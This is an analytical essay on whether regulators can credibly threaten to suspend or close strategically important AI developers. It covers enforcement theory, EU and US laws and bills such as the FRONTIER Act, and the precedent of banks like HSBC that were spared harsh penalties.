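# The credibility of severe sanctions against strategically important AI developers

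## What makes a threat of severe punishment believable?

Governments are giving regulators the power to suspend or close the companies that build the most capable AI models, while also coming to rely on those companies for defence, public services and economic growth. Suppose a regulator learns that one of these companies has released a model without the safety tests the law requires. The regulator may suspend the company's licence, which would take all its models off the market. But the army plans its supply routes with those models, hospitals and banks run software that depends on them, and developers in a rival country would readily take over the company's foreign customers. The company's lawyers also know this, and they have to advise the board on whether the regulator will ever suspend the licence.

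A severe sanction is a penalty that stops a company from developing or offering its main product, or that threatens its survival, such as the revocation of a licence, a long suspension or a crippling fine. A large fine that the company can pay out of a month's revenue is not severe in this sense.

A strategically important developer is an AI company whose sudden loss would seriously damage a country's defence, economy or standing against rivals. This depends on how hard the company would be to replace, which may not match the quality of its models. The idea is close to "too big to fail", the phrase for banks that a government will rescue rather than let collapse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the phrase fits the leading AI companies. It says one necessary element is a perception that the industry matters so much to the economy or national security that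 the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up after a disaster. A government that cannot credibly refuse to rescue a company will also struggle to make a credible threat to close it.

A threat is credible when its target expects the threatener to carry it out, because doing so would still be in the threatener's interest when the time came.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with the heaviest penalty available. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) depicts a regulator's range of responses as a pyramid, and most later writing on enforcement starts from that picture.

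Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid has six tiers. Most activity takes place at the base, where inspectors use persuasion, pointing out the breach and asking the company to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. If the company ignores the letter, the regulator moves to a civil fine and then to criminal prosecution. The fifth tier is the shutdown of a plant or the temporary suspension of a licence, and the sixth is permanent revocation, which ends the business. The area of each tier represents its share of all enforcement activity, so the pyramid narrows because regulators seldom need the higher tiers. Ayres and Braithwaite thought these penalties might suit factory safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking. They cared about the pyramid's form and expected each field to fill in its own tiers.

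The regulator moves through the pyramid by a rule game theorists call tit-for-tat. It cooperates until the company cheats, gets tougher when it does, and cooperates again once the company reforms. One reason to start gently is that an inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Another is that many managers comply out of a sense of duty and resent an inspector who treats them as crooks. But a gentle start works only if the regulator can escalate. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, argues that signalling this capacity is what motivates companies to solve problems cooperatively at the base of the pyramid.

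*Responsive Regulation* repeats a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, drawn from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War. He thought about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, about 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat against the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. If Bowles was even roughly right, the severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid matter most for their effect on the 75 per cent, who will never face them.

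Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found the pyramid's gradual escalation difficult in many respects, and suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional freedom they already want.

### When punishing is worth the cost

What would it take for a regulator to climb to the top? After a violation, the regulator will punish only if the benefit of punishing exceeds the cost:

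H + D > T + P + L

On the left, H is the harm that the sanction prevents by stopping a dangerous activity, and D is the value of deterring future offenders. On the right, T is the harm that the sanction does to third parties, such as customers, workers, investors and the state itself. P is the political damage to the officials who decide. L is legal risk, the chance of losing in court times what the loss would cost.

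The condition has no separate term for the seriousness of the violation, which matters through H, as a sign of what the company may do next, and through D, as a lesson to others. It can also lower P, since closing a company that has just enraged the public does officials less political damage. The condition is a simplification because it assumes that officials weigh consequences. Some would punish because they think the law obliges them to, and a company that believes it faces such an official has good reason to comply.

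A threat's credibility also depends on how much the decision-maker would be affected by the damage from carrying it out. If a suspension harms the army, an agency with a narrow mandate may hardly be affected, while a president or cabinet will be affected at once. So a company has to consider who would really make the decision and whether someone higher up could reverse it.

A threat of suspension can deter a company that is not sure the government will carry it out. Suppose skipping required tests would save the company $1 billion and a year's suspension would cost it $50 billion. Cheating then loses money on average if it raises the chance of suspension by more than 2 percentage points. The threat fails to deter if the company has grounds for putting the chance near zero. It also fails if the company expects the government to suspend it for political reasons whatever it does, because complying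 would not reduce the risk.

A law that grants the power to punish is necessary but does not by itself satisfy the condition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts between AI laboratories and an outside supervisor will work only with willing laboratories, so lasting oversight needs licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in law. But a clear statute mainly reduces L, leaving T and often P unchanged.

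The American prosecution of TD Bank shows how much discretion officials can keep even under a mandatory law. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters such banks, "shall issue" a notice of intention to terminate the bank's charter and schedule a hearing. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to *conspiracy* to launder money. Warren (2024), a US senator, wrote to the Attorney General that this wording had allowed the bank to escape the provision, and that prosecutors had brought other charges against its holding company, to which the provision does not apply. The Department of Justice answered that prosecutors must consider eleven factors before charging a corporation, including disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders and employees, and the effect on the public. Prosecutors had also consulted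 the banking regulators, including the Comptroller's office. The reply does not establish whether the charter provision influenced the charges. But the department had to consider third-party harm before any mandatory step could begin, and the bank paid about $3.09 billion in total without a hearing on its charter. Even a conviction for laundering would have required only the notice and the hearing, and the Comptroller could still have let the bank keep its charter.

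### Wise to make, unwise to keep

A parent driving two quarrelling children to the seaside threatens to turn the car round if either of them shouts again. The threat is sensible, because if the children believe it, the parent gets a quiet drive and everybody gets to the beach. But then one of them shouts. Turning round now would spoil the day for the parent and the quiet child, and it can't undo the shout. So the parent drives on, as the children may well have expected.

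Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best in advance stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) formalized the problem and gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses stand there, protecting them will be reasonable, so they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the dams.

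In their two-period model, π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ are the decisions that people take, and S is a measure of social welfare that depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, and a government that simply does what is best at that point will choose π₂ as if it had no influence on x₁. The best plan made in advance would have counted that influence, which enters the calculation as

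(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This expression is the effect of the expected later policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by the value of that change to society, both directly and through later decisions. Let x₁ be the company's decision on whether to run its safety tests and π₂ the regulator's decision on whether to punish. The expression is then the value of deterring this particular violation by this company, which no longer counts when the regulator has to decide. Only D, the effect on future conduct, remains. A severe sanction that was well worth threatening for both kinds of deterrence may therefore not be worth imposing for its effect on future conduct alone.

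A threat of severe punishment can lack credibility even if the regulator making it is conscientious and far-sighted. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the whole future, but nothing makes later policymakers take account of how expectations about them shaped decisions that people have already made.

The usual way to make a threat believable is to set a rule that leaves no choice for later. In the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, the simplest such rule for floods is "no flood relief, period", but the government still has to follow it when a flood comes.

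*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had looked at the same difficulty from the threatener's side. It considers threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself in advance, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays any more than that. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller, seeing this, gives way. But Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet. A legislature that orders its regulator to punish is in something like the outsider's position, since the company can lobby it to change the order.

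A threatener that has no way to bind itself can stake its reputation on a threat, pointing to the credibility its later threats would gain if it carried this one out (the term D). Having only a few leading AI developers has an uncertain effect on D. Few other companies would be there to learn from a punishment, but the regulator will deal with the same companies repeatedly, which makes a reputation for firmness more valuable.

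Schelling also concluded that, because a threat that works is never carried out, a threat is too large only if its size makes people disbelieve it. Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about sanctions too drastic to use begins with this disbelief.

### Four reasons for doubt

A company may doubt that a state will impose a severe sanction because the sanction would harm third parties, the state needs the company, the legal basis is weak, or the state fears helping a rival country. Several of these reasons usually apply at once, but they call for different evidence and remedies.

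Harm to third parties is the most familiar reason to doubt a threat of severe punishment. When a regulator closes a company, its customers lose a service, its staff lose their jobs and its investors lose their savings, though most of them had no part in the offence. The OECD's guidance to governments on inspections cites economic and social consequences and political backlash as the reason agencies very rarely shut a business when they have no milder penalty available. The harm depends a good deal on whether customers can move elsewhere. Even a very large company might be expendable if its customers could switch to another supplier within a week.

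Punishing a company that the state relies on also harms the state. This is strictly a kind of third-party harm, but it deserves separate treatment because the state also decides whether to punish. Unlike an ordinary customer, a defence ministry that would lose a tool it uses every day can telephone the regulator's superiors. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects this pressure to grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, because the most visible drawbacks of restraint will increase and the companies will gain political influence with which to lobby against it. The paper is about stopping dangerous AI development in general, but the same mechanism applies to the smaller matter of penalties for a single company. A regulator may also need the company's help to prove the breach it wants to punish. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a supervisor depends on the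 laboratory for access and for the expertise to understand what it finds, and that the people able to do the work have often worked for a laboratory or will do so later.

A sanction has weak legal footing when the power to impose it is missing, vaguely worded or untested, so that a court might strike it down. Long disuse makes this worse. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator that hardly ever uses its great powers risks losing in court, or giving in to political pressure, the first time it tries. Regulators can cover the weakness for a time by bluffing. *Responsive Regulation* discusses a study by Keith Hawkins of British water-pollution inspectors, who could obtain only trifling fines in court but kept companies in line by making escalation to prosecution look inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether such an image could last in a country as litigious as the United States.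 It probably would not last long against a rich AI developer with good lawyers. Legislators can repair weak legal footing by drafting better law, but they cannot do the same for the army's dependence on a product.

Fear of helping a rival country makes a severe sanction politically harder to impose, because officials do not want the blame for a lost lead. It may also reduce the harm that the sanction prevents, since users may move to a foreign model with weaker safeguards. How strong the fear should be depends on how far the company is ahead of its domestic competitors. If it is one of several similar companies, the others may hire its staff and serve its customers, and the country may lose little. If it is well ahead, more of the loss goes abroad. A company facing closure will always argue that the loss would be serious, and a regulator can hardly check the claim beforehand. Barnett observes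 that a state which slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind, and that states will probably accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. That confidence has to come from diplomacy and verification between governments, which a regulator deciding on one company's licence cannot provide.

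## Which severe sanctions can AI developers face?

No American statute lets a regulator suspend an AI model because its developer broke a safety rule. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the relevant part until August 2026. The American government has still forced a developer to withdraw models, using export controls that Congress wrote for other products. Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would create a power designed for AI, but none has become law.

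### Laws written for AI

The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke its duties under the Act, intentionally or through negligence, or that it withheld information or kept evaluators away from its model. Before setting a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

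A heavier power lets the Commission request, where it thinks this necessary, that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act puts no time limit on the restriction. "Request" is the Act's own word, and a provider that refuses faces the same fine of up to 3 per cent. If a company earned 20 per cent of its revenue in Europe, withdrawing all its models there for a year would cost it about that much, while refusing would cost it at most 3 per cent, at least until the Commission opened another case. Few companies would want to defy the Commission so openly, but the fine alone is a weak incentive to comply. The Commission was still preparing its first cases against American developers in December 2026.

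California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the attorney general must go to court to impose a penalty. The penalties apply to developers that fail to publish a safety framework or report a serious incident, and neither law lets the state suspend a model. Compliance can also require little. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies the California law with a framework that describes its precautions in cursory, general terms.

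### Powers written for something else

The severe powers available to the American government today come from national-security law. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum from the Biden years, covers eleven groups of them, and the Export Administration Regulations are among the most promising. These rules let the Commerce Department require a licence to export a listed item, and they define both "item" and "export" very broadly. Software can be an item, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can be an export. A developer that serves a model to millions of people over the internet cannot easily tell which of them are foreign, so an order that covers only foreigners can cut off everyone's access, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

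The Commerce Department can impose export controls on its own, on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and does not have to set an end date. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agency action. This reduces the government's legal risk, the L in the condition for punishing, but does not eliminate it. Bullock calls the powers used in June potentially legally questionable, since they were not designed for frontier AI and the company had no due process. The government would also find it hard to use them against a company that releases its model for anyone to download, because the regulations generally do not cover software published without restrictions.

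The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering industry, would reach further on paper. It empowers the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. According to the memorandum, officials could theoretically reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or order the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. But no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, never to restrict it. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, and the renewal in force when the memorandum appeared ran only to September 2025. A company could reasonably treat this threat as remote.

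As a customer, the government can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, which bars the company's products from certain defence work. The Pentagon tried to impose this designation on Anthropic in 2026.

### Does the United States already license AI models?

A licensing system forbids a company to do something until the government approves it. No country appears to license the development of frontier models as such. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with its internet regulator before they offer certain generative AI services to the public, but this rule doesn't cover training. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power, but lets the developer proceed.

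On paper, the United States is further from licensing than either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release, and it waited for the administration's approval in July before releasing the model broadly. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concluded that the new arrangement was voluntary in name only, arguing that these steps together amount to a licensing regime even though no single step creates one.

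The argument has support from libertarians as well as from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. A drug company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration can find out what the agency requires and can contest a refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private to get its models back, the government based its justification on verbal evidence, and the public still does not know what would make a model safe enough to release. Londoño also dislikes formal pre-approval.

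The label is open to dispute. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and no statute would have punished a refusal. The evidence is one forced withdrawal and one postponed launch over a few weeks. The government has mostly influenced the release of finished models, while the companies have kept training new ones. The legal memorandum's short answer was that existing powers could not support a full system of oversight. The practical question, though, is whether a developer can release a strong model against the government's wishes and expect no consequences. It probably could before June, but after June no prudent general counsel would promise that, whatever the executive order says.

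The government's threats have not necessarily become good at deterring unsafe conduct. A company cannot comply with an unpublished standard, and if it believes the outcome depends on its standing with the White House, it will spend its money on improving that standing.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed attempt to replace this improvised power with a legal one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Internal use matters because a developer may use its strongest models internally for months before releasing them to the public.

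The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

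This finding depends on the danger a model poses, regardless of whether its developer broke the rules. A developer that obeyed every rule could receive an order if its model turned out to be dangerous enough. One that skipped its audits for a year could receive an order only if somebody showed that its model posed an imminent catastrophe. Otherwise, it would face the bill's ordinary civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A regulator therefore could not threaten a stubborn offender with suspension as the next step after fines, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite meant suspension to be used in the enforcement pyramid.

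An order would come in two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary must normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this if the danger is too close. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary has by then made a full written finding and issued a final order. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, to 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a fresh finding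 on the current facts each time.

For the first 45 days no court could consider whether the order was lawful, except on a claim that the Act itself violates the Constitution. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. These terms would considerably reduce the government's legal risk in acting.

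The bill does less about the other harms of punishing a developer. A cabinet secretary would make the decision and could act without the agreement of the Under Secretary for AI Security, the new official who would run the rest of the regime. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to. Independent auditors that find an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would have to retain such an auditor, and a referral would create no duty to act. The army, the Treasury and the company's customers could therefore all lobby the person who decides. The Secretary could partly limit the harm by applying an order only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, for example by stopping public access to a model while letting hospitals keep using it.

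Two features of the bill limit what it would replace. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage or a contract dispute, could still try the older powers, and courts would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

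The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no later action by September. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version still includes a power to block dangerous models but, unlike the July bill, would not override stronger state laws.

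### Other proposals

The FRONTIER Act reworks the frontier-safety part of the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 but never introduced as a bill. Section 8 is an addition, and the earlier draft relied on fines. The Cato Institute, in an analysis of the draft's effects on free speech, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for knowingly inaccurate safety disclosures, and a requirement that auditors refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed until then, but could not tell what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the advice.

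On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explained that developers would also have to build the technical means to do so. With that requirement in place, a company couldn't object to an order by saying it has no safe way to switch a model off.

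Two stronger proposals appeared in the autumn. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

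Industry proposals have moved partly in the same direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three, with protections against political favouritism. Axios judged at the time, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the idea from releases to risky training, and suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

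The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Section 8, the Secretary can stop the model first and defend the decision later. Requiring a judge's approval in advance better protects the company against a vindictive administration, but the model stays in use while the government tries to prove the risk. After safety advocates objected to the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws.

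None of these proposals is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Which fines would hurt?

Whether a fine is severe depends on the company's size. The table applies each maximum fine to two companies. The smaller has just reached the revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top group of developers, which is $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. The larger is hypothetical and takes in $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year.

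| Maximum penalty | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 5 hours' revenue | 14 minutes' revenue |
| RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeat violation | 16 hours' revenue | 43 minutes' revenue |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual turnover | 11 days' revenue | 11 days' revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach: $1 million a day | 22% of revenue while it lasts | 1% of revenue while it lasts |
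| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order: $10 million a day | more than twice its revenue while it lasts | 10% of revenue while it lasts |

The state penalties would be an ordinary business expense for both companies. Only the European fine grows with the size of the company. For the larger company it would be about $1.1 billion, which the board would certainly take seriously but the company could pay from a month's revenue. Revenue makes the smaller company look better able to pay than it is. To be in the top group, it must also have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same three years, so it would probably be paying any fine with its investors' money. The daily penalties in the FRONTIER Act could be severe for a company like that. They could also be severe for the larger company if a court counted many violations on the same day, and the bill leaves room for argument about what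 counts as a violation.

The severe sanction for the larger company is suspension. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, and if it covered everything the company sells, the company would lose about $13.5 billion in revenue, some twelve times the largest European fine. Obeying the order would cost the company $100 million a day, while a single continuing violation would cost $10 million a day in penalties, so on money alone it would do better to disobey. The drafters seem to have anticipated this. Once the Attorney General shows a violation, the court must order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs others to, risks up to ten years in prison.

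## Why have prosecutors spared large banks from the heaviest penalties?

Governments have hardly begun to punish AI developers, but they have often had to decide how to deal with a bank that has committed crimes and that nobody wants to see close. In 2012 HSBC, a British bank, admitted that drug traffickers had laundered money through its American subsidiary, and American prosecutors settled without a conviction. In 2014 they obtained guilty pleas from Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, two other large European banks, and both banks stayed in business. Comparing the cases helps show how real the danger prosecutors feared in 2012 was.

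A bank is called "too big to jail" when the government would not punish it fully for a crime, for fear that the punishment would harm others. "Too big to fail" is about rescue. HSBC needed no rescue in 2012, so the argument was only about punishment. Both problems come from harm to third parties, and they can combine. If a government had to rescue a bank after punishing it, the government would be paying for the punishment itself. Remedies such as resolution plans (plans made in advance for winding up a failing bank) and caps on a bank's growth may therefore help with both.

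### HSBC in 2012

HSBC's American subsidiary had such weak controls that Mexican and Colombian traffickers moved at least $881 million through it. The subsidiary put Mexico in its lowest risk category for several years and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican arm. Other parts of the group helped customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma evade American sanctions by removing their names from dollar payments. Some payment messages included notes such as "do not mention Iran".

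The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) is the fullest account of how the bank avoided conviction. Republican staff wrote it during a Democratic administration, and the committee had not officially adopted it. It relies on Treasury emails that the committee obtained after about three years of letters and subpoenas. The Justice Department let the staff read some of its documents but did not hand any over. The emails are therefore good evidence of what prosecutors told the Treasury, but weaker evidence of why the department's leaders decided as they did.

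On 4 September 2012, during a weekly call between agencies, the head of the department's money-laundering section said it was considering asking HSBC to plead guilty. A Treasury official called this a "bombshell". According to the emails, the section wanted a guilty plea to offences under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to guard against money laundering, but not to the sanctions offences. The committee's staff describe this more broadly, as a recommendation to prosecute HSBC.

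British regulators were on the call too. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied in the Treasury Secretary. Cayman Compass' *HSBC avoided criminal charges over fears of 'systemic risk'* quotes his warning that if HSBC lost its American licence, doubts about its ability to clear dollars "would risk destabilizing the bank globally". Clearing dollars means passing dollar payments between banks through the American financial system, and an international bank can hardly operate without doing so. Osborne also complained that the United States was treating British banks more harshly than its own.

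When the agencies spoke again on 11 September, the department was still "very strongly considering" a prosecution, but its leaders wanted to understand the consequences first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could not rule out a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world, and said that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. The FSA asked that any guilty plea be planned carefully and that every agency have contingency plans beforehand, but it did not argue against prosecution itself.

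Prosecutors then told the other agencies very little for almost two months. On 7 November HSBC's senior managers came to Washington to argue against a guilty plea, and the Attorney General, Eric Holder, appeared at the meeting. The Justice Department offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays and reforms. The offer was "take-it-or-leave-it", and Holder wanted to announce the settlement by 14 November.

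HSBC was still negotiating on 4 December, when it returned "heavily edited" documents, and it got better terms. In the first draft, an executive whose business failed its compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. The final agreement covered only senior executives and said they *could* lose it. The draft had also left the bank and its staff open to prosecution for knowingly handling payments for people and groups under American sanctions as terrorists or weapons proliferators. The final version gave them conditional protection for payments the bank had already disclosed. The department announced the five-year agreement on 11 December. HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, which one analyst put at roughly five weeks of the bank's income.

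HSBC may have missed the deadline because its lawyers doubted that the department would prosecute on 15 November if there was no deal. The department feared the consequences of prosecuting and had just decided against it, so its ultimatum was not very credible.

Worry about the financial system also can't explain why no HSBC executive faced charges, since trying one banker does not close a bank. Prosecutors may have lacked proof against particular people, although the Manhattan district attorney, who took part in the settlement, said senior managers had known of the sanctions offences and approved them.

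### The department's explanation

In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. After much criticism, he told a House committee in May that people had misconstrued him. He said banks were "not too big to jail" and that the Justice Department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. A week later Mythili Raman, the acting head of the department's criminal division, testified that harm to others was "never the dispositive factor" in declining to charge a company.

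Prosecutors could properly consider the harm, since the department's guidelines instruct them to do so. In a September 2012 speech, Lanny Breuer, Raman's predecessor, argued that a deferred prosecution agreement punishes, deters and reforms a company as effectively as a guilty plea does, because the company has to admit wrongdoing, pay, improve its controls and face prosecution if it breaks the terms.

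Weak evidence probably doesn't explain HSBC's case, because the bank admitted the facts. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* treats the emails as proof that Holder lacked the will to prosecute. This goes slightly too far, because no email records his reasons. Fear of the consequences still best explains the sequence of events, even if Raman was right that it was never the only consideration.

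The department seems to have made its decision without an independent estimate of the harm it was trying to avoid. When it asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, the Treasury answered that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most alarming forecasts came from the bank's home government and its home regulator, the FSA, both of which had reasons to protect it. Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the Federal Reserve, complained to a Treasury official that the FSA was taking a light touch on enforcement at the industry's request. Even so, the FSA may well have been right about the danger.

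### The charter rule

Regulators feared a guilty plea more than a deferred prosecution agreement with the same fine, mainly because of the charter rule that Senator Warren cited in the TD Bank case. Under that rule, which Congress passed in 1992, the Comptroller is required to start charter proceedings only if a bank is convicted of money laundering itself. Proceedings are optional after a conviction for Bank Secrecy Act offences, which was the kind of plea prosecutors had in mind for HSBC.

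Before ending a charter, the Comptroller must consider how much senior officers knew, whether the bank had policies to prevent the offence, how fully it cooperated, what controls it has added since, and whether the local community would still have adequate banking services. These required factors do not include world financial stability. The bank can challenge the decision in court.

So HSBC was several steps away from closure. A small chance of a very large harm can still outweigh everything else in the decision to punish. Take the T in the condition for punishing, the harm to third parties, and split it:

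T = T₀ + q × Tᵣ

A conviction does some harm directly and risks further harm if it leads to the loss of the bank's charter. Suppose that closing HSBC's American bank would do $500 billion of damage and that a conviction had a 2 per cent chance of causing the closure. The conviction would then add an expected $10 billion of harm, about five times what HSBC paid. A deferred prosecution agreement avoids this added harm because it involves no conviction. The FSA's warning suggested an even greater risk, because if other banks would stop dealing with HSBC as soon as the Comptroller announced a hearing, much of the damage would follow even if the bank kept its charter.

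In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, criminal prosecution is the fourth tier and permanent revocation of a licence is the sixth. The charter rule links the two, so prosecutors who seek a conviction risk a revocation. Congress presumably hoped that a rule would make the threat firmer than an official's discretion would. But the rule bound only the Comptroller. Prosecutors could still decide whether to seek a conviction, and those who feared its consequences could settle for less. The automatic step at the top of the pyramid therefore made criminal prosecution harder to use. In the HSBC case, even an optional step was enough to have this effect.

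The same problem weakened HSBC's agreement. The department reserved the right to prosecute the bank fully if it broke the terms, and Breuer's defence of such agreements relied on this threat. But a prosecution in 2015 would have raised the same question about the bank's charter as one in 2012.

### Do convictions destroy companies?

Prosecutors had seen a large firm collapse after an indictment. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had destroyed documents about its audits of Enron, the energy company that failed in an accounting scandal. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) describes contentious plea talks between the firm and the Justice Department. When the talks broke down in 2002, the government charged Andersen with one count of obstructing justice. The firm essentially collapsed before any verdict, according to an alert by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges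 (2014). A jury convicted it in June, and by August it had closed in the United States. Nearly all of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. According to the Cato Institute, it did so because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict on almost no proof of culpability.

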